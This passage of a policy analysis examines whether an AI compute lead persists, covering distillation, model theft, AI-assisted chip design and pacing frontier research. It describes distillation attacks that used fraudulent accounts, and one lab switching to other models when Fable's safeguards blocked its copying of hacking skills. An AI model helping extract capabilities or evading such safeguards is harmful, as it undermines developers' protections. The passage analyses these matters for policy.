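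Their example has three developers: a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual. After one round of improvement, only the large company can train a model with a new ability. The medium-sized company can do so after a second round, and the individual after a third. By then the large company has a much better model, because each improvement helped it too. Similarly, a shared method usually leaves the ratio between two labs' effective compute unchanged, while a scale-dependent innovation increases it.

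Smaller developers can catch up if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now barely improves their accuracy.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (July 2026), Fogelson, Brown and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They compare two developers who both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, one with an exponentially growing training budget and the other with a fixed budget. On any measure with an upper limit, the gap between the developers eventually closes. The paper calls measures on which the gap closes "meek" and those on which a gap remains "mighty". A measure without an upper limit is generally meek only if it grows extremely slowly with compute, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

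Two developers' models can look close on one measure and far apart on another. A model's success rate on one-hour tasks can't exceed 100%, so the smaller developer eventually catches up on that measure. The length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate has no such limit, and the larger developer stays ahead on it. The speed of AI research seems more like task length, at least until algorithms approach their own limit.

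The theorem assumes that all developers share algorithmic progress. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that a leader may keep some of it secret, which could make catching up much slower. They argue that the smaller developer would still catch up in the long run on measures with an upper limit, if some progress is still shared. Mertens and colleagues find that some efficiency gains belong to particular developers, and conclude that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. Gaps on meek measures also widen before they close, so catching up eventually is little help to a developer that is behind if an intelligence explosion takes only a year or two.

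### What automation would change

Automated researchers don't change employers or talk about their work socially. A lab that relies on them can also give fewer people access to its methods. In Dean's forecast, about 2,000 employees at a leading American lab have access to its most important recent secrets through 2026. Automation and tighter security reduce that number to 200 during 2027, and then to about 100. Dean still thinks those 200 would probably include at least one spy or someone acting under coercion.

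Today, tight security makes collaboration harder and may drive researchers away. AI Futures Project expects many of them to quit if a lab isolates them on a military base and bans phones. Such measures would do less harm to an automated lab, but its AI systems could create new leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with broad access to a lab's code might show restricted material to the wrong employees.

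Labs may also keep their best models to themselves. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected a public release. Participants also mentioned factors that work against secrecy, including the need to earn money, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. If a lab never announces a breakthrough, rivals may not know there is anything to copy. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) argues that people with access to the best existing solution can improve it in small steps, while outsiders have to surpass it without seeing it.

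Leaks might not speed up along with research. If a spy can send out one kilobyte a month and the lab starts making ten times as many discoveries, the same leak reveals a much smaller share of them.

AI could help rivals reconstruct a method from a few clues. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes training a small model to direct a much larger one in reproducing research results, though so far only on short tasks that need few chips. Automated researchers could also make rivals more likely to discover the same method independently.

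Reproducing a method faster shortens only part of a rival's delay. Suppose a leader keeps a method secret for ten months, as OpenAI did with o1, and a rival then needs four months to reproduce it. If AI makes the rival's work ten times as fast, reproduction takes 12 days, but the ten months of secrecy remain unless the rival finds the method independently. If the leader's research also goes ten times as fast, the leader makes more than eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress before the rival starts to copy.

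## How far can a rival get by copying the leader's models?

A rival that can't find out how the leader trained a model can still copy much of what the model does. The usual way is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI considers it the most convincing explanation of how labs with little compute might keep up. Distillation needs only the access that paying customers have.

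### How distillation works

From the laggard's side, the process has four steps:

1. The lab writes a large set of tasks in the areas where it wants to improve and sends them to the stronger model, the teacher.
2. It discards the wrong or poor answers.
3. It trains its own model, the student, to produce the answers that remain.
4. It continues with reinforcement learning on tasks that the student attempts by itself.

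Distillation originally referred only to training the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible output. An outsider usually sees only the output the teacher produced, and so learns less from each answer.

The teacher model can do more than supply answers for the rival's model to copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against set criteria, with the grades serving as rewards for reinforcement learning. A lab can also have the teacher write tens of thousands of practice tasks. In both cases, some of the computation needed to train the rival's model runs on the leader's chips.

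Training a model on the leader's answers takes few chips. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model, R1, into smaller models using about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, or roughly three weeks on one H100. Epoch AI estimates that R1's own training took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about 5,000 times as many. But this comparison understates the compute behind the smaller models, because they started as Qwen models that Alibaba had already trained.

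### How much compute does it save?

The models distilled from R1 show how much performance a model loses when it is smaller than its teacher. AIME and MATH are sets of competition math problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
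| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has many more parameters in total, which may be why the largest student scores nine points lower on GPQA despite doing almost as much calculation per token. The smallest student gets most of R1's score on MATH but scores only nine points above random guessing on GPQA.

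The savings therefore depend heavily on the test. For the same score, distillation cut the training compute needed by several times on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch AI is wary of both results and looks for evidence from models that do well across many tests:

- Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound.
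- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they imitate. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models often do worse at recalling facts.

One of these examples measures data and the other measures model size, and neither converts neatly into compute. In April 2026, Epoch AI tentatively judged that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If that factor is four, the remaining gap is 2.5-fold. At the current rate of growth in AI chips, the laggard's delay would then fall from 23 months to nine.

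An outsider may save less than this, because DeepSeek and OpenAI could see everything their own teacher models produced, while a rival sees only what the leader shows its customers. Distilled models can also do better on popular benchmarks than on other work. None of the three benchmarks in the table tests research taste, so they give little idea of how well the student model would do as an automated researcher.

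Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open language models, argues that distillation can't explain all of the catching up. Epoch AI uses Lambert's guess of 10,000 tokens per exchange to estimate that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1. Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. But learning to reason well in many settings typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning. The laggard still has to build the practice tasks and needs chips to run its model's many attempts at them.

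### What American companies allege

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits and systematically collected its models' outputs.

Anthropic made further accusations over the summer. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a letter accusing Alibaba of the largest known campaign against Anthropic. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese labs, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table gives Anthropic's minimum counts of exchanges with Claude.

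| Developer | February disclosure | September disclosure | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu AI | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | |

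The seventh lab, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers. The table can't be used to rank the labs because the periods differ too much, and an exchange isn't necessarily a new training example. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

These counts come from Anthropic alone. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* warns that nobody has independently verified such figures, even though SCSP, an American think tank, wants stronger protection against distillation. Anthropic also has an interest in the figures, because it argues that distillation makes export controls look less effective than they are and that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips.

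The argument about chips is only partly convincing. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 trillion tokens. Training a model with as many active parameters as R1 on all those tokens would take less than a tenth of the compute used to train R1. A chip shortage therefore limits copying much less than it limits training the original student model or doing reinforcement learning after the copying.

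The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) make a stronger claim about Chinese labs' dependence on distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, they call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. Some of their details are hard to accept as written. They list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 months after R1 came out. The list makes sense only if it also covers later versions of DeepSeek's models.

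### How the accused have replied

Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. Xian said Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on July 1, 2026, and K3 came out on July 15.

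Given the dates, Fable's outputs are very unlikely to have shaped most of K3's training, but Moonshot had time to add some at the last minute. Training on a few billion tokens is quick, and Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Moonshot may also have used other Claude models. Anthropic says that in one ten-day period Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, the great majority of them to Opus models. Xian could therefore be right about Fable even if Moonshot did distill Claude.

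Other replies dispute whether distillation is wrong more than whether it happened. Several AI experts told their followers that the accusations were "political" or "reckless", and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) appeared in China's state-run *Global Times*. The article quotes Tian Feng, who describes distillation as common practice and the accusations as an attempt to hold China back. Tian is a former head of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused too.

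Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told a congressional commission in April that it was unclear whether distillation breaks American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, doubted that a bill then before the Senate would do much to stop distillation. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China's government has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

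Even if the counts are all accurate, they don't show how much distillation helped. SCSP gives K3 a score of 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, against 163 for Fable 5. If each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, Moonshot was a little more than one doubling behind. Either distillation or Moonshot's own engineering could explain why the gap was so small, and SCSP notes that benchmark scores can't separate the two.

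### Borrowing the leader's automated researchers

A rival with access to the leader's model can also use it for research. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to build training infrastructure, create reinforcement learning environments and study model designs. SenseTime allegedly had Claude launch and monitor its training runs. Anthropic's *2028* argues that using American models for research helps Chinese labs stay close.

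Using the leader's model directly may speed up a rival's research more than distilling it would. Claude runs on chips in American companies' data centers, so a Chinese lab that uses it gets automated researchers without giving up any of its own chips. The lab still needs its own chips for experiments. Under Greenblatt's rougher exponents, a leader with 3.5 times the compute does automated research 2.6 times as fast as the laggard. If the laggard could rent enough AI labor to match the leader's, the leader would be only 1.9 times as fast, entirely because it has more compute for experiments.

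A laggard would find it difficult to match the leader's AI labor by paying to use the leader's models. It would need hundreds of thousands of copies while the leader was trying to ban it, and the leader could cut off its access at any time. It would also have only the models that the leader sells, while the leader's own staff could be using better ones.

### Stealing the model itself

A thief who takes a model's weights gets an exact copy, without the losses of distillation, and can run it without the owner's permission. The accusations against the seven labs concern outputs, not weights. Lohn thinks China's motives for theft used to be limited but are growing, partly because the best models now provide an advantage in hacking. Those motives are still mixed, because Chinese companies seem to compete more on cheap, widely available models than on having the most capable one.

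In *AI 2027*, theft doesn't let the thief catch up. Six months after the theft of Agent-2, DeepCent still works at half OpenBrain's pace.

Part of the difference comes from chips, which limit how many copies of a stolen model the thief can run. In the earlier calculation from Dean's forecast, a leading lab ran 300,000 copies of its model on 4,000 specialized chips. A thief with 3.5 times fewer of the same chips could run about 86,000 copies at the same speed. Running the model on ordinary chips would be harder still. Its parameters fill 5 terabytes and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the thief would need 63 H100s just to hold them.

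A lab that has just stolen a frontier model can offset this for a while, because it doesn't need to train one. In Dean's breakdown for early 2027, training runs and synthetic data take 57% of a lab's compute, while experiments and AI researchers together take 20%. If the lab moved all of the 57% into research, its research compute would almost quadruple. With 3.5 times fewer chips than the leader, it could briefly match the leader's research compute.

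But the thief's discoveries would not improve its AI researchers until it trained a new model, and for that it would need the chips it was using to run the stolen one. Meanwhile the leader would be training a successor to the stolen model. To keep up without large training runs of its own, the thief would have to keep stealing new models.

### What if leaders keep their best models to themselves?

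A rival can distill a model only if it can use that model. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which aren't available to the general public, while the September counts for its other models add up to about 190 million exchanges. The lack of detected attempts is weak evidence that restricting access works.

Leading labs may soon restrict access to more of their models. Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources in a November article for Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones.

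These concerns are about safety, but keeping models internal would also leave rivals with only older models to copy.

The faster research goes, the more this sets the rival back. Suppose distillation saves a laggard a factor of four in compute. At the ordinary pace, with algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, the leader needs about 15 months to gain the same factor by improving its methods. At ten times that pace, it needs about six and a half weeks. If the last public model is a few months old by then, distilling it does little to close the gap. So copying is a good reason to doubt that today's compute lead produces a large lead in models, but it is a weaker reason once AI does most of the research and the best models stay internal.

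For this to happen, though, every leading lab would have to hold back. Anthropic says that when Fable's safeguards frustrated Zhipu's attempt to copy the model's hacking skills, Zhipu's staff switched to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's top model because they thought those models had weaker protections. A lagging lab can learn from the best model that anyone sells, so one company's restraint accomplishes little if a close competitor keeps releasing its models.

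Companies also need revenue to pay for their chips. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, but neither company said it would stop releasing frontier models. One option under discussion is to offer outsiders only products for particular fields, such as science or enterprise work. A rival could still collect outputs from those products, but they would show less of what the model can do. Labs already distill their own models into cheaper versions for customers. If a leader sold only those, a rival would have to train on the outputs of a distilled model instead of the original.

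Keeping models internal also makes them more attractive to steal. Lohn made this point about Mythos, noting that China could learn its capabilities only by stealing it. A lab that withholds its best model to protect its lead therefore also has to protect the weights, and a single theft would give a rival more than months of distillation could.

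## Could automated research widen the hardware lead itself?

A rival that steals a model still has to run it on its own chips. If automated researchers can design better chips, or help make more of them, the leader could turn its research lead into a larger compute lead, and copying its models would do even less to close the gap. Hardware improvements take longer than algorithmic ones, though, because a new chip has to be manufactured before a lab can use it, while a better algorithm can go into the next training run.

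### Three loops with different delays

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). AI can improve its own software, design better chips or build more chips, and each of these leads to more or better AI to continue the work. The table gives their estimates, which they call very rough.

| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Possible gain in effective compute |
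|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model, but days or weeks for some improvements made after training | 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make the chips | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10⁵, using energy captured on Earth |

The probabilities assume that AI already does all the relevant work and that neither regulation nor conflict gets in the way.

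The hardware loops are slower than the software loop but probably stronger. Historically, each doubling of the inputs to hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computation per dollar, compared with Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of 1.2 doublings for software. The hardware return would be lower if only the amount of thinking doubled and the laboratories stayed the same size, but Davidson and colleagues still expect more than one doubling.

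They also expect AI to automate software research first. An AI lab can collect data on its own staff's work, but many chip engineers work at other companies and learn their skills from more experienced colleagues. Hardware experiments also happen in the physical world, so it is harder to give an AI quick feedback. Automating chip production would also require advanced robots.

A factory can start making chips with a new design within weeks. But if Nvidia's revenue is a fair guide to output, the industry needs about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist. A lab could collect enough new chips for one large training run in less time.

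### From an idea to a running chip

| Step | What happens | How much of it AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers choose the chip's calculating units, memory and connections | Nearly all |
| Circuit design | They describe the circuits in code | Nearly all |
| Verification | They simulate the circuits and check that they work | Most, though simulations take computing time |
| Layout | They place the circuits on the chip and wire them together | Most |
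| Manufacture | A factory builds the circuits on silicon wafers, layer by layer | Little |
| Testing | Engineers look for faults in the first chips | The analysis, but not the making of corrected chips |
| Packaging | A factory joins the processor to its memory | Little |
| Installation | Builders put the chips into servers and connect a data center to power | The planning, but little of the construction |

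The first four steps are cognitive work. They end at "tape-out", when the designers send the finished layout to the factory.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is the best evidence that AI can shorten these steps. OpenAI and its partner Broadcom went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Tom's Hardware puts the usual time for such a chip at 18 to 24 months, so they saved roughly a year. According to OpenAI, AI helped the team explore possible designs and get through each round of measurement and verification faster.

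The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis take the schedule as proof that AI is speeding up chip design, but they also credit a large budget, pragmatic design decisions and a very good team. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom reuses much of its circuitry from one chip to the next. Nobody has published an estimate of how long the same team would have taken without AI.

Much work also remained after tape-out. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing the chip and planned to start serving customers with it later in the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Jalapeño is designed to run models, not train them, so if OpenAI used it for research, it would mainly allow the company to run more automated researchers.

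### What has AI contributed to chip design?

The longest-running example is AlphaChip, a Google system that places large circuit blocks on a chip. Google trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding layouts with short wires and little congestion. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than human experts' layouts. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says that Google used it in three generations of its own AI chip, the TPU. *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), by AlphaChip's developers, adds that with each generation the system placed more of the blocks and beat human experts by a wider margin.

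Outsiders haven't been able to confirm that AlphaChip beats existing tools. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) ran AlphaChip and several alternatives on public chip designs, then had commercial software finish the wiring. On three of the designs, AlphaChip's layouts needed 9% to 44% more wire than those of a commercial tool. AlphaChip's developers had objected that an earlier test by the same group skipped the system's training on previous chips and used far less computing power than Google had. The updated test tried to address these objections, but Cheng and colleagues still list the effect of training on previous chips as an open question.

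*Nature* warned readers in 2023 that critics had questioned the paper's performance claims, and withdrew a favorable commentary, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). A year later, *Nature* removed the warning and published an addendum with more details of the method. One critic, quoted in Communications of the ACM, asks why Google doesn't run the public benchmarks itself if AlphaChip works. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is decent evidence that it is useful, but doesn't show that the best alternative would have done worse. Even if every claim is true, placing blocks is only part of one step in chip design, and usually takes engineers weeks or months.

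A newer Google system, AlphaEvolve, works on code. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes three results that bear on compute:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.
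- A faster way of dividing up a large calculation sped up one component of Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.
- A rewritten arithmetic circuit for a coming TPU does the same calculation without some unnecessary bits. Google's standard design software found the same saving independently at a later stage.

The first two don't require manufacturing, so Google could use them immediately, but they are small. If AI compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a 0.7% gain equals about two days of growth.

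By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to improve the design of its next TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for choosing what to keep in a chip's fast memory, a job that had taken people months. Google hasn't said how much AlphaEvolve improved a whole TPU or shortened its schedule, which would matter most for Google's hardware lead.

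Nvidia is using AI agents too, along with faster processors for simulation and verification. *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company's Vera processor ran this design software 1.5 times as fast as a competing AMD chip in early tests. Nvidia is using Vera to help design its successor, Rosa, which is not due until 2028.

The start-ups are more ambitious. One claims that its AI agents designed a processor that did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional core (Downing, *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, 2026). On the 15 test programs that the agents hadn't used for tuning, the figure was 3.83. People chose the test programs (TechSpot, *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient*, 2026), and the results come from tests done before anyone had manufactured the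 chip. The processor is also general-purpose, so the gain may not carry over to AI chips.

Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese survey of the industry, says AI is cutting the chip design cycle from 18–24 months to less than a year. A test that Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents released in October suggests AI is still far from doing the work alone. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. ChipAgents wanted a difficult test and sells tools for this kind of work, so the score is weak evidence of how much AI helps an experienced engineer. On current evidence, it is plausible that AI saves a year when people are in charge, but no fully automated chip designer exists yet.

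### Why factories are harder to speed up

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. To raise it, engineers change one of the hundreds of steps in the manufacturing process, run more wafers and inspect the results. AI might choose better changes and trace faults sooner, but each wafer still spends weeks or months in the factory. That wait limits how many rounds of trial and error fit into a year, as a long training run does.

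Chipmaking machines are also scarce. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints very fine circuit patterns with light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the equipment. Epoch AI estimates that new factory equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive and that a major upgrade takes about two years in all. AI already helps with lithography calculations, and Google DeepMind reports that the chipmaking start-up Substrate used AlphaEvolve to run its simulations several times faster. That could eventually lead to better patterns or machines, but it won't shorten the wait for equipment from ASML.

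AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Jalapeño uses the newest type, HBM4, so it has to compete for supply with the leading Nvidia and AMD chips. If memory makers can't expand production quickly, a lab with an excellent processor design might take a larger share of the world's AI chips without adding much to the total.

Construction takes longest. Epoch AI estimates one to two years for an ordinary large data center and four to five years for a new cutting-edge chip factory. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in the compute a lab wants adds about a year to the wait. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) calculate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. Companies already have this strong incentive to build quickly and are still waiting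 for permits and grid connections, so better planning alone probably wouldn't speed up construction much.

These delays can be shortened. Elon Musk's company xAI built a data center for more than 100,000 chips in 122 days. Epoch AI mentions robots and AI-optimized plans as ways to build faster, but calls the idea very speculative.

### When would the extra compute arrive?

Suppose a lab fully automates its AI research and on the same day starts designing a chip twice as powerful as its current one. The design would ordinarily take 21 months, but AI cuts that to nine. Either way, the lab needs six more months to get the first chips made, tested and running. The number of chips it has doubles every year, and once the new design is available, every chip it adds uses that design.

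| | Ordinary design | Design finished a year sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Design finished | Month 21 | Month 9 |
| First new chips running | Month 27 | Month 15 |
| New chips make up half the lab's stock | Month 39 | Month 27 |

In month 27, designing the chips faster gives the lab 1.5 times the compute it would otherwise have had. With a compute exponent of 0.75, it does research about 1.4 times as fast. The benefit then fades, because the lab would have started getting the better chips even at the ordinary design speed. By month 39, its compute is only 1.17 times what it would have been. To keep the advantage, the lab has to finish designing each later generation early as well.

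A software explosion could be mostly over by the time the new chips arrive. At Davidson and Houlden's median settings, an automated lab completes 26 of a possible 44 software doublings in its first year, before any of the new chips are running. In month 27, 1.5 times the compute lets the lab run 1.5 times as many AI copies, which is equivalent to 0.6 of a doubling.

Other delays can also offset the year saved in design. If the chips need a new data center that takes two years to build, and the lab starts building on the first day, the data center opens in month 24. The faster chip is ready in month 15 and has to wait nine months, so the lab gains only three months from finishing the design a year early. It could avoid the wait by replacing older chips in its existing data centers. If the lab also needs a new chip factory, it waits four or five years no matter how quickly it designs the chip.

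Better hardware matters more if the software explosion is weak or stops early, because the leader's advantage then depends mainly on its chips. Davidson and colleagues consider it fairly plausible that software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, leaving hardware to drive a slower second phase. In another of their scenarios, the software explosion goes much further and produces AI that can shorten the hardware delays. The example assumes these delays stay fixed, so it may underestimate what a very capable AI could do.

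### Does faster chip research favor the leader?

Anthropic expects advanced AI to shorten research cycles in semiconductors, so that a country ahead in AI widens its lead in chips and other technologies. The American labs have more automated engineers and can send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the world's best chips. Davidson and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion driven by software and chip technology to involve the United States and its partners in the chip industry, especially Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Those partners would share some of the power because they control parts of the chipmaking process.

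The leading lab doesn't necessarily keep the gain, though. If AI helps Nvidia design a better chip, Nvidia can sell it to every American lab, including the ones that are behind. A lab benefits more than its rivals if it designs its own chips, as Google does and OpenAI is starting to do. OpenAI and Broadcom plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips. Between countries, export controls keep more of the benefit on the American side.

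The hardware gap may be widening even without much help from AI. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that puts the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China had been spending heavily on its chip industry for years before the American controls began, but it still has no access to EUV machines and can't make high-bandwidth memory at scale.

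However, a laggard can copy known solutions. Chinese engineers already know that EUV lithography works and what a good AI chip looks like. Automated engineers could help them work through patents, analyze equipment they own and design substitutes for what they can't buy.

China might not need the best AI to get most of the benefit of automated research. Suppose it is eight years from making advanced chips in large numbers, with four years of design and analysis and four of building and testing machines. AI that makes the design and analysis ten times as fast would reduce the total to 4.4 years, and AI that makes it five times as fast would reduce the total to 4.8 years. Doubling the research speed saves less than five months here because the physical work still takes four years. AI also helps the leader develop its next generation of chips, so China could become self-sufficient much sooner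 and still be behind.

This example may be too generous to the laggard, since much of the necessary knowledge isn't in patents or papers. Huxiu describes data and existing designs as the main barriers for AI in chip design, because most real designs stay inside the companies that made them. Factory experience is probably even harder to obtain. An automated engineer without that knowledge would have to rediscover it through physical tests, which could easily extend the four years of building and testing.

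AI Futures Project emphasizes how far behind China is in AI hardware. SMIC, China's main maker of advanced chips, gets lower yields and worse performance than TSMC. One of Huawei's large AI systems needs about twice the chip and memory area of Nvidia's equivalent to match its performance, even though it uses Taiwanese wafers and South Korean memory. Replacing these with Chinese parts could make the system even less efficient.

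The same group thinks an explosion in the 2030s would favor China, partly because China already has an advantage in energy. Davidson and colleagues also expect countries that can expand their industry quickly, naming China and the Gulf states, to do well if the explosion depends on building factories, mines and power plants. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy show how quickly such an advantage can shift. The United States is currently one of the two most attractive places in their rankings to build a data center, but one extra year of delay would put it in fifth place.

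The leader gains most from automated chip research if that research comes early, while China still lacks the machines to use a better design. AI Futures Project's scenario puts the crucial period in 2027 and 2028. Without any speed-up from AI, the group expects large-scale Chinese production in the early 2030s at the earliest. Automated engineers would have to bring that date forward by several years to affect such an early intelligence explosion, and China would still have to build the machines and learn to run them.

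## Could the leader spend its advantage on safety and stay ahead?

If China can't make large numbers of advanced chips before the 2030s, the United States will probably keep its compute lead for several years. People who agree that the lead speeds up research disagree about what to do with it. Anthropic wants to widen it with tighter chip controls, aiming for models 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, expected compute to produce a "self-reinforcing cycle" that makes the leader harder to catch. Parrack accepts the same link between chips and research speed, but concludes that the United States can deliberately slow its most advanced research and stay ahead.

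Parrack calls this "pacing". Labs would run frontier research below full speed, for example under a compute cap, while continuing to deploy AI. According to IFP, an American policy think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help develop the tools for pacing internationally.

Chip controls protect the surplus that a slowdown would use up, so the two policies are partly compatible. Anthropic also wants a lead partly for safety reasons. It argues that a close race pushes companies to release models without enough testing and makes governments reluctant to regulate them.

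### How much compute does it take to keep pace?

Suppose an American lab has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival, their models are equally capable, and the rival uses all its compute for research. The American lab can match the rival's research speed with 1 ÷ 3.5, or about 29%, of its own compute, leaving about 71% for safety research, security or customers. This is true for any compute exponent, because the two labs are equally fast when they have equal research compute.

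To stay twice as fast as its rival, the leader needs four times the rival's research compute at an exponent of 0.5 and about 2.5 times at 0.75. The table shows what share of the leader's own compute that would be. A share above 100% means the leader doesn't have enough.

| Leader's compute ÷ rival's | To match the rival | To be twice as fast, exponent 0.5 | To be twice as fast, exponent 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
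| 2 | 50% | 200% | 126% |
| 3.5 | 29% | 114% | 72% |
| 9 | 11% | 44% | 28% |

A lab with 3.5 times China's compute can keep its research twice as fast as China's and have 28% of its compute left over if the research is automated. If it relies on human researchers, it can't stay twice as fast even by putting all its compute into research. Parrack also suggests setting research compute at twice China's, which would take 57% of the lab's compute and make its research 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast.

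Matching a rival's research speed preserves a lead in methods, but not necessarily in models. If the 29% also has to cover training, the leader's next models will get no more training compute than the rival's. At 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index per doubling, a 3.5-fold advantage in training compute adds about 8 points, close to the 9-point gap in the earlier example of a seven-month lag. The leader could exempt its final training runs from the cap. If these take a tenth of each lab's research compute, the total rises only from 29% to 36%. But many supporters of pacing want to delay larger models too.

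Parrack also thinks a slowdown might delay progress only a little, because rushing causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Setbacks of that size could justify a modest slowdown. But a lab could slow all the way to its rival's speed without losing progress only if setbacks at full speed would take up between five and a half and seven and a half months of every year.

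### Proposals that go below the rival's speed

Some proposals would leave much less than 29% for research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests that companies devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety work whose results they publish. That leaves 5% for improving capabilities. In its model, the group assumes that these limits start once AI has fully automated coding, and that the safety work advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

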